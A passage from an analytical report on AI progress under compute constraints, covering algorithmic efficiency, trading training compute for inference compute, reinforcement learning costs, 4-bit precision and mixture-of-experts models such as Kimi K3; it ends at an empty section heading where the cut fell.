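A comparison of two complete systems supports the same conclusion. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software that makes fuller use of the chips. The split is a guess, but excluding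 cheaper hardware leaves a saving of about 100-fold, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

### Would the gains continue with fixed compute?

Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, since most past gains needed large training runs. This suggests that algorithms complement compute rather than substitute for it.

But scale dependence means only that a method is worth more to a laboratory with more compute, which does not establish that compute and better algorithms are gross complements, with σ below 1. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, machines are also worth more to a company with more workers, yet σ is 1 and output has no ceiling. Compute would cap progress only if researchers eventually ran out of improvements for training runs of a fixed size. Gundlach and colleagues tested existing methods, so their results cannot settle whether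 that will happen. If a laboratory gets no more chips, the Transformer's advantage stops growing, but the laboratory keeps the savings it already has.

The results do show that efficiency improved faster in the past than should be expected with fixed compute. In an earlier version of the reconstruction, which Forethought used, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, doubling every 7 months. If every run had been held at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. Almost all of that smaller gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, which developers cannot repeat.

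The question matters most in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software at an accelerating rate without additional chips. Many models of this process depend on a parameter r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In the second case, the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI systems' ability to find them. An estimate of r that includes gains from larger training runs is too high if training runs cannot grow.

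In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this objection but argues that the error is probably small. Suppose the gain from mixture-of-experts models is 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25. If researchers discover the method when runs are small and measure its gain after years of growth in compute, they will credit the algorithm with much of the improvement that came from the extra compute. Davidson thinks that AI companies avoid most of this error by comparing each new model with the previous year's methods.

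In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It estimates how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the new model. To remove the effect of the larger run, it would also train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 operations, and repeat the comparison.

| | Usual comparison | Compute held fixed |
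|---|---|---|
| Operations used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Operations the 2025 methods would need | 10 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The two gains are fairly close because compute grew only threefold between the models. The Transformer does not affect either comparison, because both years' methods include it. The problem is much worse for public estimates that compare today's models with those of a decade ago.

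Whether the remaining error is small enough to ignore depends on r. Because growth rates are logarithmic, cutting the yearly gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about a quarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates a closely related measure of the returns to research at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Lowering that central estimate by a quarter would bring it to about 0.8, below the threshold. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to the uncertainty about an explosion than all the other inputs combined. Companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing the figures in Davidson's second column, as Davidson urges.

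A comparison at fixed compute still differs from a world without new chips. Researchers in 2026 may have found their new methods only because they could test them in larger runs. Forethought describes such methods as locked until compute reaches a certain level. A method whose advantage grows with scale is also easier to notice in a large run, where even a poor version of it beats a carefully tuned older method.

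This could make progress at fixed compute either slower or faster than in the past. It would be slower if researchers had already found most of the methods that work at the current scale. But if compute stopped growing just after a large expansion, researchers might still have many methods to find that the added compute had made workable.

A compute shortage could also change what researchers look for. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. A shortage would give them more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, much as higher energy prices redirected inventors after 1973. Past gains at small scale would then understate what researchers could find under a shortage. Cunningham and colleagues say they have yet to add such a response to their model.

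There is little direct evidence of such a shift at the leading laboratories, because they have not yet had to work with fixed compute. But Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought that better data was a more likely reason than scale-dependent algorithms. This is evidence against the view that progress depends strictly on larger training runs. It is weaker evidence about how a general shortage of chips would affect progress, because the companies' total computing power was still growing quickly and they could use more of it for research and for running their models.

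## Replacing training compute with computation at the time of use

A developer who cannot afford a larger training run can spend more inference compute on each answer instead. The developer pays for training once but pays for the extra inference compute with every question. This trade is therefore attractive for a few valuable questions, such as open problems in mathematics, but expensive for a chatbot with millions of users. Developers of popular chatbots often do the opposite and train small models for longer so that each answer is cheap.

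### Ways to spend more on an answer

A model uses more compute when it writes more text. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that on some science and mathematics tests, a non-reasoning model of similar scale would need ten times the training compute to do as well.

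In repeated sampling, the model attempts the same problem many times, and a checker picks out a successful attempt. For a computer program, the checker might be a set of automatic tests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of solving it and 500 give 99 percent. The same may not hold across a whole test with an average success rate of 1 percent. If the rate is 2 percent on half the problems and zero on the rest, no number of attempts will solve more than half.

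A model can also revise its earlier answers, or a search program can generate several possible next steps with it, score them and continue from the best. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, chose the mix of revisions and fresh attempts according to the difficulty of each mathematics question. In the best case, 64 attempts allocated this way did better than 256 independent ones. However, their model turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones when revising, so they used a checker or a majority vote to choose among the versions.

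Developers also run teams of agents, in which copies of a model work on different parts of a task and check one another's results. A team finishes sooner than a single agent would, but every agent adds to the compute used.

### Measured exchange rates

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how far each technique could let developers trade training compute against inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists their results in orders of magnitude, which the table converts to ordinary factors. In each row, a developer can cut training compute by up to the first factor by increasing inference compute by the second, or do the reverse.

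| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Changing model size and length of training | 16× | 5× |
| Pruning (removing less useful parameters) | about 10× | about 10× |
| Tree search in games | 40× | 40× |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 10× | 28× |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that, as a rule of thumb, each technique saves about one order of magnitude of compute in either training or inference in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude in the other. When checking outputs takes little compute, a developer can usefully increase inference compute by up to six orders of magnitude, although even that replaces only three orders of magnitude of training compute.

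These estimates predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla made a newer comparison during a fellowship with the technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international halt to superintelligence development. The comparison uses GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, leading models trained with around 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the test, while those trained with around 10^25 needed 111,300.

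Ruiloba Portilla describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The gap in compute is smaller still, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third as many parameters. Its answers then take about 4.5 times as much compute as the larger model's.

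That rate is better than the 2023 rule of thumb, but it is rough because the comparison relies on estimates of training compute and mixes models from different companies and dates. Some of the difference may come from better training methods.

The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day and trained the larger with about nine times the compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where models act as customer service agents, the smaller one gained more. The larger model's advantage in gains from extra tokens was generally greatest on the harder tests, so extra inference seems to be a poorer replacement for training on those tests.

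### When the trade pays

Suppose a model takes T operations to train and c operations per answer, and gives q answers over its lifetime. Total compute is T + q·c. If the developer uses s times less compute for training and m times more for each answer, the total becomes T/s + q·m·c. The second option uses less compute when

q·c/T < (1 − 1/s)/(m − 1).

The left side is the compute the original model would spend on answers, as a fraction of its training compute. The 2023 figures for repeated sampling with expensive checks are s = 10 and m = 28, which make the right side 0.033, so the trade saves compute only if the original model would spend less than 3.3 percent of its training compute on answers. At m = 4.5, the limit rises to 26 percent.

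For example, suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and takes 10^25 operations to train. At two operations per active parameter for each token, a 5,000-token answer takes 10^15 operations. The table compares this model with one that needs a tenth of the training compute and 28 times as much compute per answer.

| Answers over the model's lifetime | Total with more training (10^24 operations) | Total with more inference (10^24 operations) |
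|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.0 | 1.03 |
| 100 million | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| 333 million | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 281 |

A laboratory with a million hard research questions would save about 90 percent of its compute. A service that answers a billion questions a day would reach the break-even point in eight hours, or in less than three days at m = 4.5. After that, it would use more compute in total than if it had done the larger training run, and the difference would grow every day.

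The formula counts only compute. A laboratory might still choose the second option beyond the break-even point if it could not assemble enough chips for the larger training run, or if each answer were very valuable. But if each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can serve only 1 percent as many users, which matters most when inference capacity is scarce.

Snell and colleagues tested the break-even on mathematics questions. They compared a small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and was trained on the same amount of text. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can use

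M + 3 · (training tokens/inference tokens) · (M − 1)

times its original inference compute before the totals are equal. The 3 is the ratio of training to inference compute per token. With light use, at 0.16 inference tokens per training token, the small model could spend 258 times as much on its answers. At 22 inference tokens per training token, it could spend only 16 times as much. Extra inference generally won on easy and medium questions when use was light, while the larger model usually won on hard questions or when use was heavy.

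A developer who can predict demand can also choose the split between training and inference that minimises total compute. In Epoch AI's example, a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If using ten times as much training compute lets it cut inference compute tenfold, it needs 20 units in total instead of 101. In general, if multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a developer divide inference compute by 10^α, total compute is lowest when training gets α/(α + β) of it, which is half when α and β are equal.

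This trade between training and inference compute follows a Cobb-Douglas isoquant, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, but only over a limited range. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the combinations of training compute and tokens that give the same score form rough L shapes, as they would if σ fell toward zero at the extremes. Inference compute can therefore replace some training compute near today's mix, but this is weak evidence about what would happen if training compute became very scarce.

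### Small models trained for longer

When many people will use a model, the reverse trade is more valuable. A developer can train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla formula recommends, a practice called overtraining. Reaching the same loss this way takes more training compute, but the smaller model uses less compute for each answer.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, looked for the model size that minimises

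6·N·D + 2·N·D_inf,

where N and D are parameters and training tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula, and D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process in use. The loss has to stay the same. For a developer who wants the quality of a standard 30-billion-parameter model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text. Training then takes 29 percent more compute, but use takes 55 percent less, and the total falls by 28 percent. With 2 trillion tokens of use, replacing a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one saves 17 percent.

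Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to see whether very long training stops helping. A model with 150 million parameters was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times the usual ratio. But the gains at such ratios were smaller than a formula fitted to ordinary training runs would predict, so the savings may also be smaller.

Overtraining is common. According to Ruiloba Portilla, the typical model has shrunk by about 42 percent a year relative to the size that the Chinchilla formula recommends for its training compute. Overtraining requires more text as well as more compute, so a shortage of training data makes it harder to reduce the compute needed for inference.

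Developers can also combine the two trades by overtraining a small model and then sampling from it many times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave each model the same training and inference budgets, so smaller models got more attempts. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters and about 27 attempts succeeded 50 percent of the time. A model with 455 million parameters, trained at about the usual ratio of data to parameters, had two attempts and succeeded 27 percent of the time. A model succeeded if any of its attempts was correct, so the result assumes a perfect checker, and all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

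### Where returns flatten

Most checkers make mistakes, and more attempts cannot correct them. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 20 percent of its attempts and a faulty program that still passes the tests in 5 percent. If it keeps trying until a program passes, that program will be correct 80 percent of the time. A model that is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt will do better, however many attempts the weaker model is allowed.

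Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in models writing short programs. They used the standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to find the faulty programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more of these, and many could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited compute. When they subtracted a penalty for each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. Proof checkers are an exception because they never accept an invalid proof, which is one reason mathematics suits repeated sampling so well.

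The theory in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly implies that extra inference is a better use of compute than extra training only if the model that scores the answers is good and the task is easy enough.

Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. Ord writes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that on many reasoning tests, 100 times as much inference compute raises a model's score from about 20 to 80 percent, or roughly 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that in every group, scores eventually levelled off as models used more tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, though, and on most tests they could use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

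A small reasoning model can beat a much larger model that answers directly, yet use more compute to do so. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on answers from the same teacher, with and without its reasoning. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model with reasoning scored 55 percent, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model without it. But if the smaller model's answers are seven times as long, it uses about 1.5 times as much compute as the larger one. At equal compute, larger models without reasoning usually did at least as well as smaller models with it. Reasoning was better only on open-ended tasks and in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

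Wasted tokens were part of the problem. Wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as correct ones because small models often explored dead ends or restated the question.

Some gains from extra compute can also be had without it. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) passed each token through some of a trained model's layers twice, which raised the compute per token by at least a quarter. This improved the average score of a 0.8-billion-parameter model from 44 to 48 percent, but forcing the original model to stop reasoning and answer before it ran out of tokens raised its score to 54 percent. The extra passes still helped a little when both versions had this rule, but they gave no significant gain in models with 4 or 9 billion parameters.

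### Turning costly answers into training data

Distillation can replace some of the compute a model needs each time it is used with compute used once in training. The developer lets a model use a lot of compute on a set of problems, keeps the best answers, and trains another model to produce similar answers with less compute. Developers with few chips also use this method, including some in China.

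In the worked example, generating ten million answers with 28 times the usual compute per answer would take 2.8 × 10^23 operations, or 28 percent of the smaller model's training compute. If a model trained on those answers could match their quality in one attempt, the developer would no longer have to use 28 times the compute on every question.

The method can also produce a model better than any that existed before, because the teacher can be the same model with more time to think. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go this way, is the clearest example. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes how it worked:

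1. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search that consulted the model thousands of times to choose better moves.
2. Training taught the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen and who would win.
3. The improved model guided the search in the next round of games.

After 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the model still reached 3,055, so training had built much of the benefit of search into the model.

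Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which makes good play easy to recognise. Among language model tasks, mathematics and programming come closest to this. For essays or business advice, the developer has no reliable way to select the best answers, and distillation can pass on the checker's mistakes. In October 2025, Ord noted that no laboratory was known to have repeated AlphaGo Zero's improvement with a language model.

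Even ordinary distillation may not preserve all of the original model's capabilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Some models may also be too small to acquire broad abilities, whatever they learn from.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Reasoning models learn to use long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord argues that additional compute for this training achieves much less than additional inference compute.

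The argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord found a similar pattern in later models. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same results.

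The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because it began as a tiny part of training. If it grew from 1 to 10 percent of the compute used for pre-training, total training compute rose by only about 9 percent. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that companies were close to this point and that most further gains from reasoning would require more tokens per answer. The extra compute per answer does not fall as the number of users grows.

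Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that this cost may be temporary. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell threefold over the eight months. Epoch AI estimated that such costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year, the same range that *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives for the price of a fixed benchmark score.

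Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. Ord's main estimate relies on a few points from charts that don't show absolute amounts of compute, and better algorithms can change how quickly performance improves with compute. In one smaller study, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with additional compute as an older one.

Epoch AI and Ord partly agree. Epoch AI accepts that extra inference is often more efficient on tasks a model can already solve. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, so the two are partly complements. The figure of 10,000 applies to models that have already learned to reason, and a model without that training might not catch up by thinking 100 times longer.

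Ord is right that the newest capabilities can be expensive to use when they first appear. Epoch AI's trend shows how quickly such costs fall, and implies that a 100-fold cost would disappear in two to three years. That is quick for a business but slow for a laboratory that wants to use its best model immediately. *The Price of Progress* attributes the falling prices partly to more efficient hardware and economic forces, and partly to better algorithms. A shortage of chips could slow the price declines that come from hardware and economic forces just when developers most needed cheaper answers.

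## Getting more from the same chips and power: low precision, sparsity and mixture-of-experts

A chip can do more operations per second with the same power if each one uses numbers with fewer bits, and a model can skip operations that add little to its answer. Developers can use both methods when chips or electricity are short. The largest savings come from mixture-of-experts models, but these need more memory, which was scarce in 2026.

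### Shorter numbers

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and the rest hold the mantissa, or significant digits. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, keeps the 8 exponent bits and therefore almost the same range, but has only 7 mantissa bits. A common 8-bit format has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. The 4-bit format has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Quantisation means converting numbers to a shorter format.

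Multiplying numbers with short mantissas takes much less circuitry. As in long multiplication, a chip multiplies every digit of one mantissa by every digit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the number of digits. Counting the leading digit that the formats don't store, multiplying two FP32 numbers takes 576 digit products, two BF16 numbers 64, and two 4-bit numbers 4. The circuits that add up the results shrink less, because they have to work in higher precision.

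Halving the bits in a number also halves the memory it takes up and the data the chip has to fetch. Fetching data can use far more energy than arithmetic. Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014, for an older generation of chips, that a 32-bit multiplication took 3.7 picojoules and a 16-bit one 1.1, while reading 32 bits from main memory took hundreds of picojoules.

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an Nvidia report, gives the speed of each format on two of the company's Blackwell-generation chips. NVFP4 is Nvidia's own 4-bit format, and the others are industry standards.

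| Format | Bits per number, with scaling factors | Speed on GB200 | Speed on GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 1× | 1× |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 2× | 2× |
| MXFP6 | 6.25 | 2× | 2× |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 4× | 6× |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 4× | 6× |

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) gives a peak rate of 2.25 × 10^15 BF16 operations a second for the B200, a chip of the same generation. If the chip draws one kilowatt in either format, each operation takes 0.44 picojoules in BF16 and 0.11 in a 4-bit format. Chips older than Blackwell have no circuits for 4-bit floating-point formats, so owners have to replace them to get this gain.

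### Scaling factors

Most numbers inside a model are too small for the 4-bit format. Weights between −0.12 and 0.12, for example, would all round to zero. The software therefore divides each block of numbers by a shared scaling factor before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards. In this example the factor would be 0.02, which turns the largest weight into 6. A weight of 0.045 becomes 2.25, rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.04.

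One unusually large number can make the rest of its block less accurate. If the block also contains a 2.4, the factor rises to 0.4, so the weight of 0.045 becomes 0.11 and rounds to zero. Smaller blocks reduce the number of values affected. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as factors, while NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and more exact factors, so it needs slightly more memory.

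Nvidia's training method adds two more safeguards. In one step of training, it first mixes the numbers in a random, reversible way, which spreads large values over many positions. It also rounds some numbers up or down at random. For example, 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the errors cancel on average.

### The cost of 4-bit training

In 2024, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues tried to predict how far developers could shorten the numbers. From 465 training runs with up to 1.7 billion parameters, they concluded that low precision acts like a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters stored in P bits does about as well as a full-precision model with

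N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))

parameters, where γ is a fitted constant. Each bit removed therefore does more harm than the one before. They estimated that 7 or 8 bits make the best use of training compute, and that going below 4 bits would require disproportionately large models. They also found that quantising a model after training does more damage the more text it has learned from, which is a problem for small models trained for longer than usual.

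Later experiments reduced training precision to 4 bits, which raised the loss slightly but persistently. Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, once mostly in 4 bits and once in 8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 percent higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62 percent. The 4-bit model did worse on programming, scoring 56.7 against 59.5, although Nvidia suspects noise in the tests. Switching to BF16 for the last stage of training narrowed the gap in loss.

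Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, combined the best parts of several 4-bit training methods. After a trillion tokens, the loss was less than 1.2 percent higher than with BF16 training for a model with 8 billion parameters, and less than 0.81 percent higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Both models kept the last 15 percent of their layers in BF16. When every layer used 4 bits, training of the 8-billion-parameter model broke down after about 300 billion tokens.

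Short experiments do not reliably reveal such failures. In Agrusa and colleagues' tests, the ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a gap of only 0.588 percent, but its 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on just 60 billion tokens.

A 1 percent gap in loss is larger than it sounds, because most of the loss is unavoidable. Under the published Chinchilla constants, only about 0.25 of the Chinchilla model's loss of 1.94 was avoidable, and cutting the total loss by 1 percent would take roughly 1.7 times the training compute.

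The speed-up is also smaller than the chip's specifications suggest. If 85 percent of the matrix arithmetic runs four times as fast and 15 percent stays in BF16, the matrix arithmetic as a whole runs 2.8 times as fast. Dividing by 1.7 leaves a speed-up of about 1.6 times, compared with at most 2 times for 8-bit training. On a GB300, the same calculation gives about 2 times. These results fit Kumar and colleagues' estimate that 7 or 8 bits are best, but the calculation may be too pessimistic, because Nvidia's test scores fell much less than the loss would suggest.

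After 4 bits, only two halvings remain, to 2 bits and to 1. The layers that need high precision limit the benefit further. Even if the other 85 percent took no time, training could run at most 6.7 times as fast as in BF16, or 2.4 times as fast as with today's 4-bit methods on a GB200. Low precision does less harm when using a model than when training it, because small errors do not build up over millions of updates. But each number still needs at least one bit, and the scaling factors take up a larger share of the total space as the numbers shrink.

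### Skipping weights and words

Researchers can set half of a large model's weights to zero with little harm to its performance. In principle this halves the multiplications, but zeros scattered at random give almost no speed-up on ordinary AI chips, whose circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and cannot skip individual entries.

Since the Ampere generation, Nvidia's chips have had circuits for a pattern in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores the other two with short labels for their positions and does half the multiplications, which in theory doubles its speed. In 2023, Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh measured speed-ups of about 1.5 to 1.8 times for individual layers, and Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured 1.24 times for a whole model with 7 billion parameters. The fixed pattern also usually harms a model more than the same number of freely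 placed zeros.

Sparse attention skips tokens instead of weights. In full attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about 5 × 10^11 comparisons for a text of a million tokens. Comparing each token with only 2,000 others would cut that number by a factor of 250, not counting the work of choosing which tokens to compare. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that its version ran the attention calculation up to nine times as fast as a standard program on texts of 64,000 tokens. If attention takes half of the total time, a ninefold speedup in attention makes the whole model 1.8 times as fast. The gain mostly disappears on short texts because attention takes little of the total time.

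Mixture-of-experts models avoid the problem of scattered zeros because they skip large blocks of weights together. They also keep those weights for other tokens.

### Routing in a mixture-of-experts model

In each layer of an ordinary (dense) model, every token passes through the same large block of weights after the attention step. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through a few of them. Training adjusts both the experts and the choice of experts for each token to lower the loss. The experts do not correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry.

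A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released its weights in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot built it on Kimi K3, which has the same totals. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes what happens when a token reaches one of K3's expert layers:

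1. The token arrives as a list of 7,168 numbers. A small set of weights called the router turns them into a score between 0 and 1 for each of 896 experts.
2. The router adds a correction to each score and picks the 16 experts with the highest totals.
3. The layer compresses the token to 3,584 numbers and passes them to the 16 experts, each of which produces a new list of the same length.
4. The layer adds up these lists, weighted by the original scores, and expands the result to 7,168 numbers.
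5. Two shared experts process the original token as well, and the layer adds their output.

The correction keeps the work evenly spread. Without it, the router can send too many tokens to a few experts, so some chips fall behind while others wait. In the method Sarkar and colleagues describe, training raises an expert's correction after the expert receives too few tokens and lowers it after too many. The correction affects which experts process a token, but not how much their output counts.

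The dimensions on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page show where the model's parameters are. Each expert has about 33 million, and 92 of the 93 layers have 896 experts each, so the experts hold 2.72 trillion parameters, or about 97 percent of the total. But each token uses only 16 of these experts per layer, which account for 49 billion of the 104 billion active parameters. The other active parameters are in the attention layers, the shared experts and other parts that every token uses.

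### Compute saved at equal loss

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to measure how much compute mixture-of-experts saves. They kept the operations per token constant and varied the number of experts, so that the share active ranged from 0.8 to 100 percent. At each training budget, the loss fell as the active share fell.

At 10^22 operations and with the best size of expert, their formula for the compute saving is approximately

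(A + 0.016)^(−0.65),

where A is the active share. With 3.1 percent of the experts active, a dense model needs about 7 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Halving the active share raises this to about 9. The formula also has a ceiling: the saving stays a little under 15 however small the active share becomes. Larger training runs save more, making this a scale-dependent innovation. At 10^20 operations, the saving with 3.1 percent active is only about 4.5.

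Tian and colleagues tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with a seventh of the compute.

This is stronger evidence than comparisons between product generations, which mix the effects of many changes. For example, Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of the company's previous model, K2, but that figure includes the effects of changes to attention, training and data.

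Tian and colleagues' finding that sparser is better applies to a given amount of compute. Two papers that instead took the number of total parameters as given reached different results. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) finds that the loss rises if the active share falls below an optimum. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) recommends as many total parameters as memory allows, but also as many active experts as possible. A developer with plenty of memory but little compute should therefore add inactive experts, while one with little memory should activate more of the experts it can store.

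### What sparsity costs

Counting operations leaves out the time chips spend waiting. The experts of a large model do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across many. With 32 chips, each holds 28 of K3's 896 experts per layer. At every layer, each token's numbers have to go to the chips that hold that token's 16 experts, and the results have to come back before the next layer can start.

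Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon estimated how much this matters by fitting a scaling law to about 150 training runs and combining it with a model of how fast a cluster of chips could train each design. Like Tian and colleagues, they found that the loss kept falling as models got sparser, up to the sparsest models in their data, which had 98.5 percent of their parameters inactive. But on 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.7 times as long per operation as the least sparse one.

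For a fixed number of chips and days, the best share of inactive parameters was therefore lower, between about 91.5 and 96.3 percent. In one example with 256 chips and 20 days, the best model had 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion. It used 36 percent fewer operations than the design that got the most arithmetic out of the chips, but had a lower predicted loss.

The speeds of four real training runs, the largest with 250 billion parameters, fell in the predicted order. The predicted best designs are less certain, since the 256-chip example extrapolates to about 150 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the scaling law. The training software was also fairly basic, and software that does more calculation while data is moving could make very sparse models more attractive.

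Mixture-of-experts models also need more text than dense models. By Tian and colleagues' formulas, the best use of 10^22 operations is to train a dense model on about 180 billion tokens, or a model with about 8 percent of its experts active on 320 billion. If text runs short, repeating it works less well than it does for dense models. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixtures-of-experts "overfit more to repeated data."

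The main drawback of mixture-of-experts is memory use, because the model has to store every expert even though each token uses few of them. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese site ITHome, reports that K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in BF16 and 1.4 terabytes in 4 bits. At 179 gigabytes per B200 chip, storing them takes at least 32 chips in BF16 or 8 in 4 bits. A dense model with 104 billion parameters needs about as much arithmetic per token as K3.1 Pro, but its 4-bit weights would fit on one chip.

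A chip also has to read weights from memory before it can use them. Operators normally process many users' tokens together, so that one read serves all of them. Sharing reads works less well with experts, because different tokens need different ones. If tokens pick their experts independently, 100 tokens need over 80 percent of K3's experts between them, and 256 tokens need 99 percent. The chips then read nearly all 2.8 trillion parameters for each batch, about 27 times as many as in the dense model with the same arithmetic. To read as few parameters per token as the dense model does, they need a batch roughly 27 times as large.

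### A worked comparison

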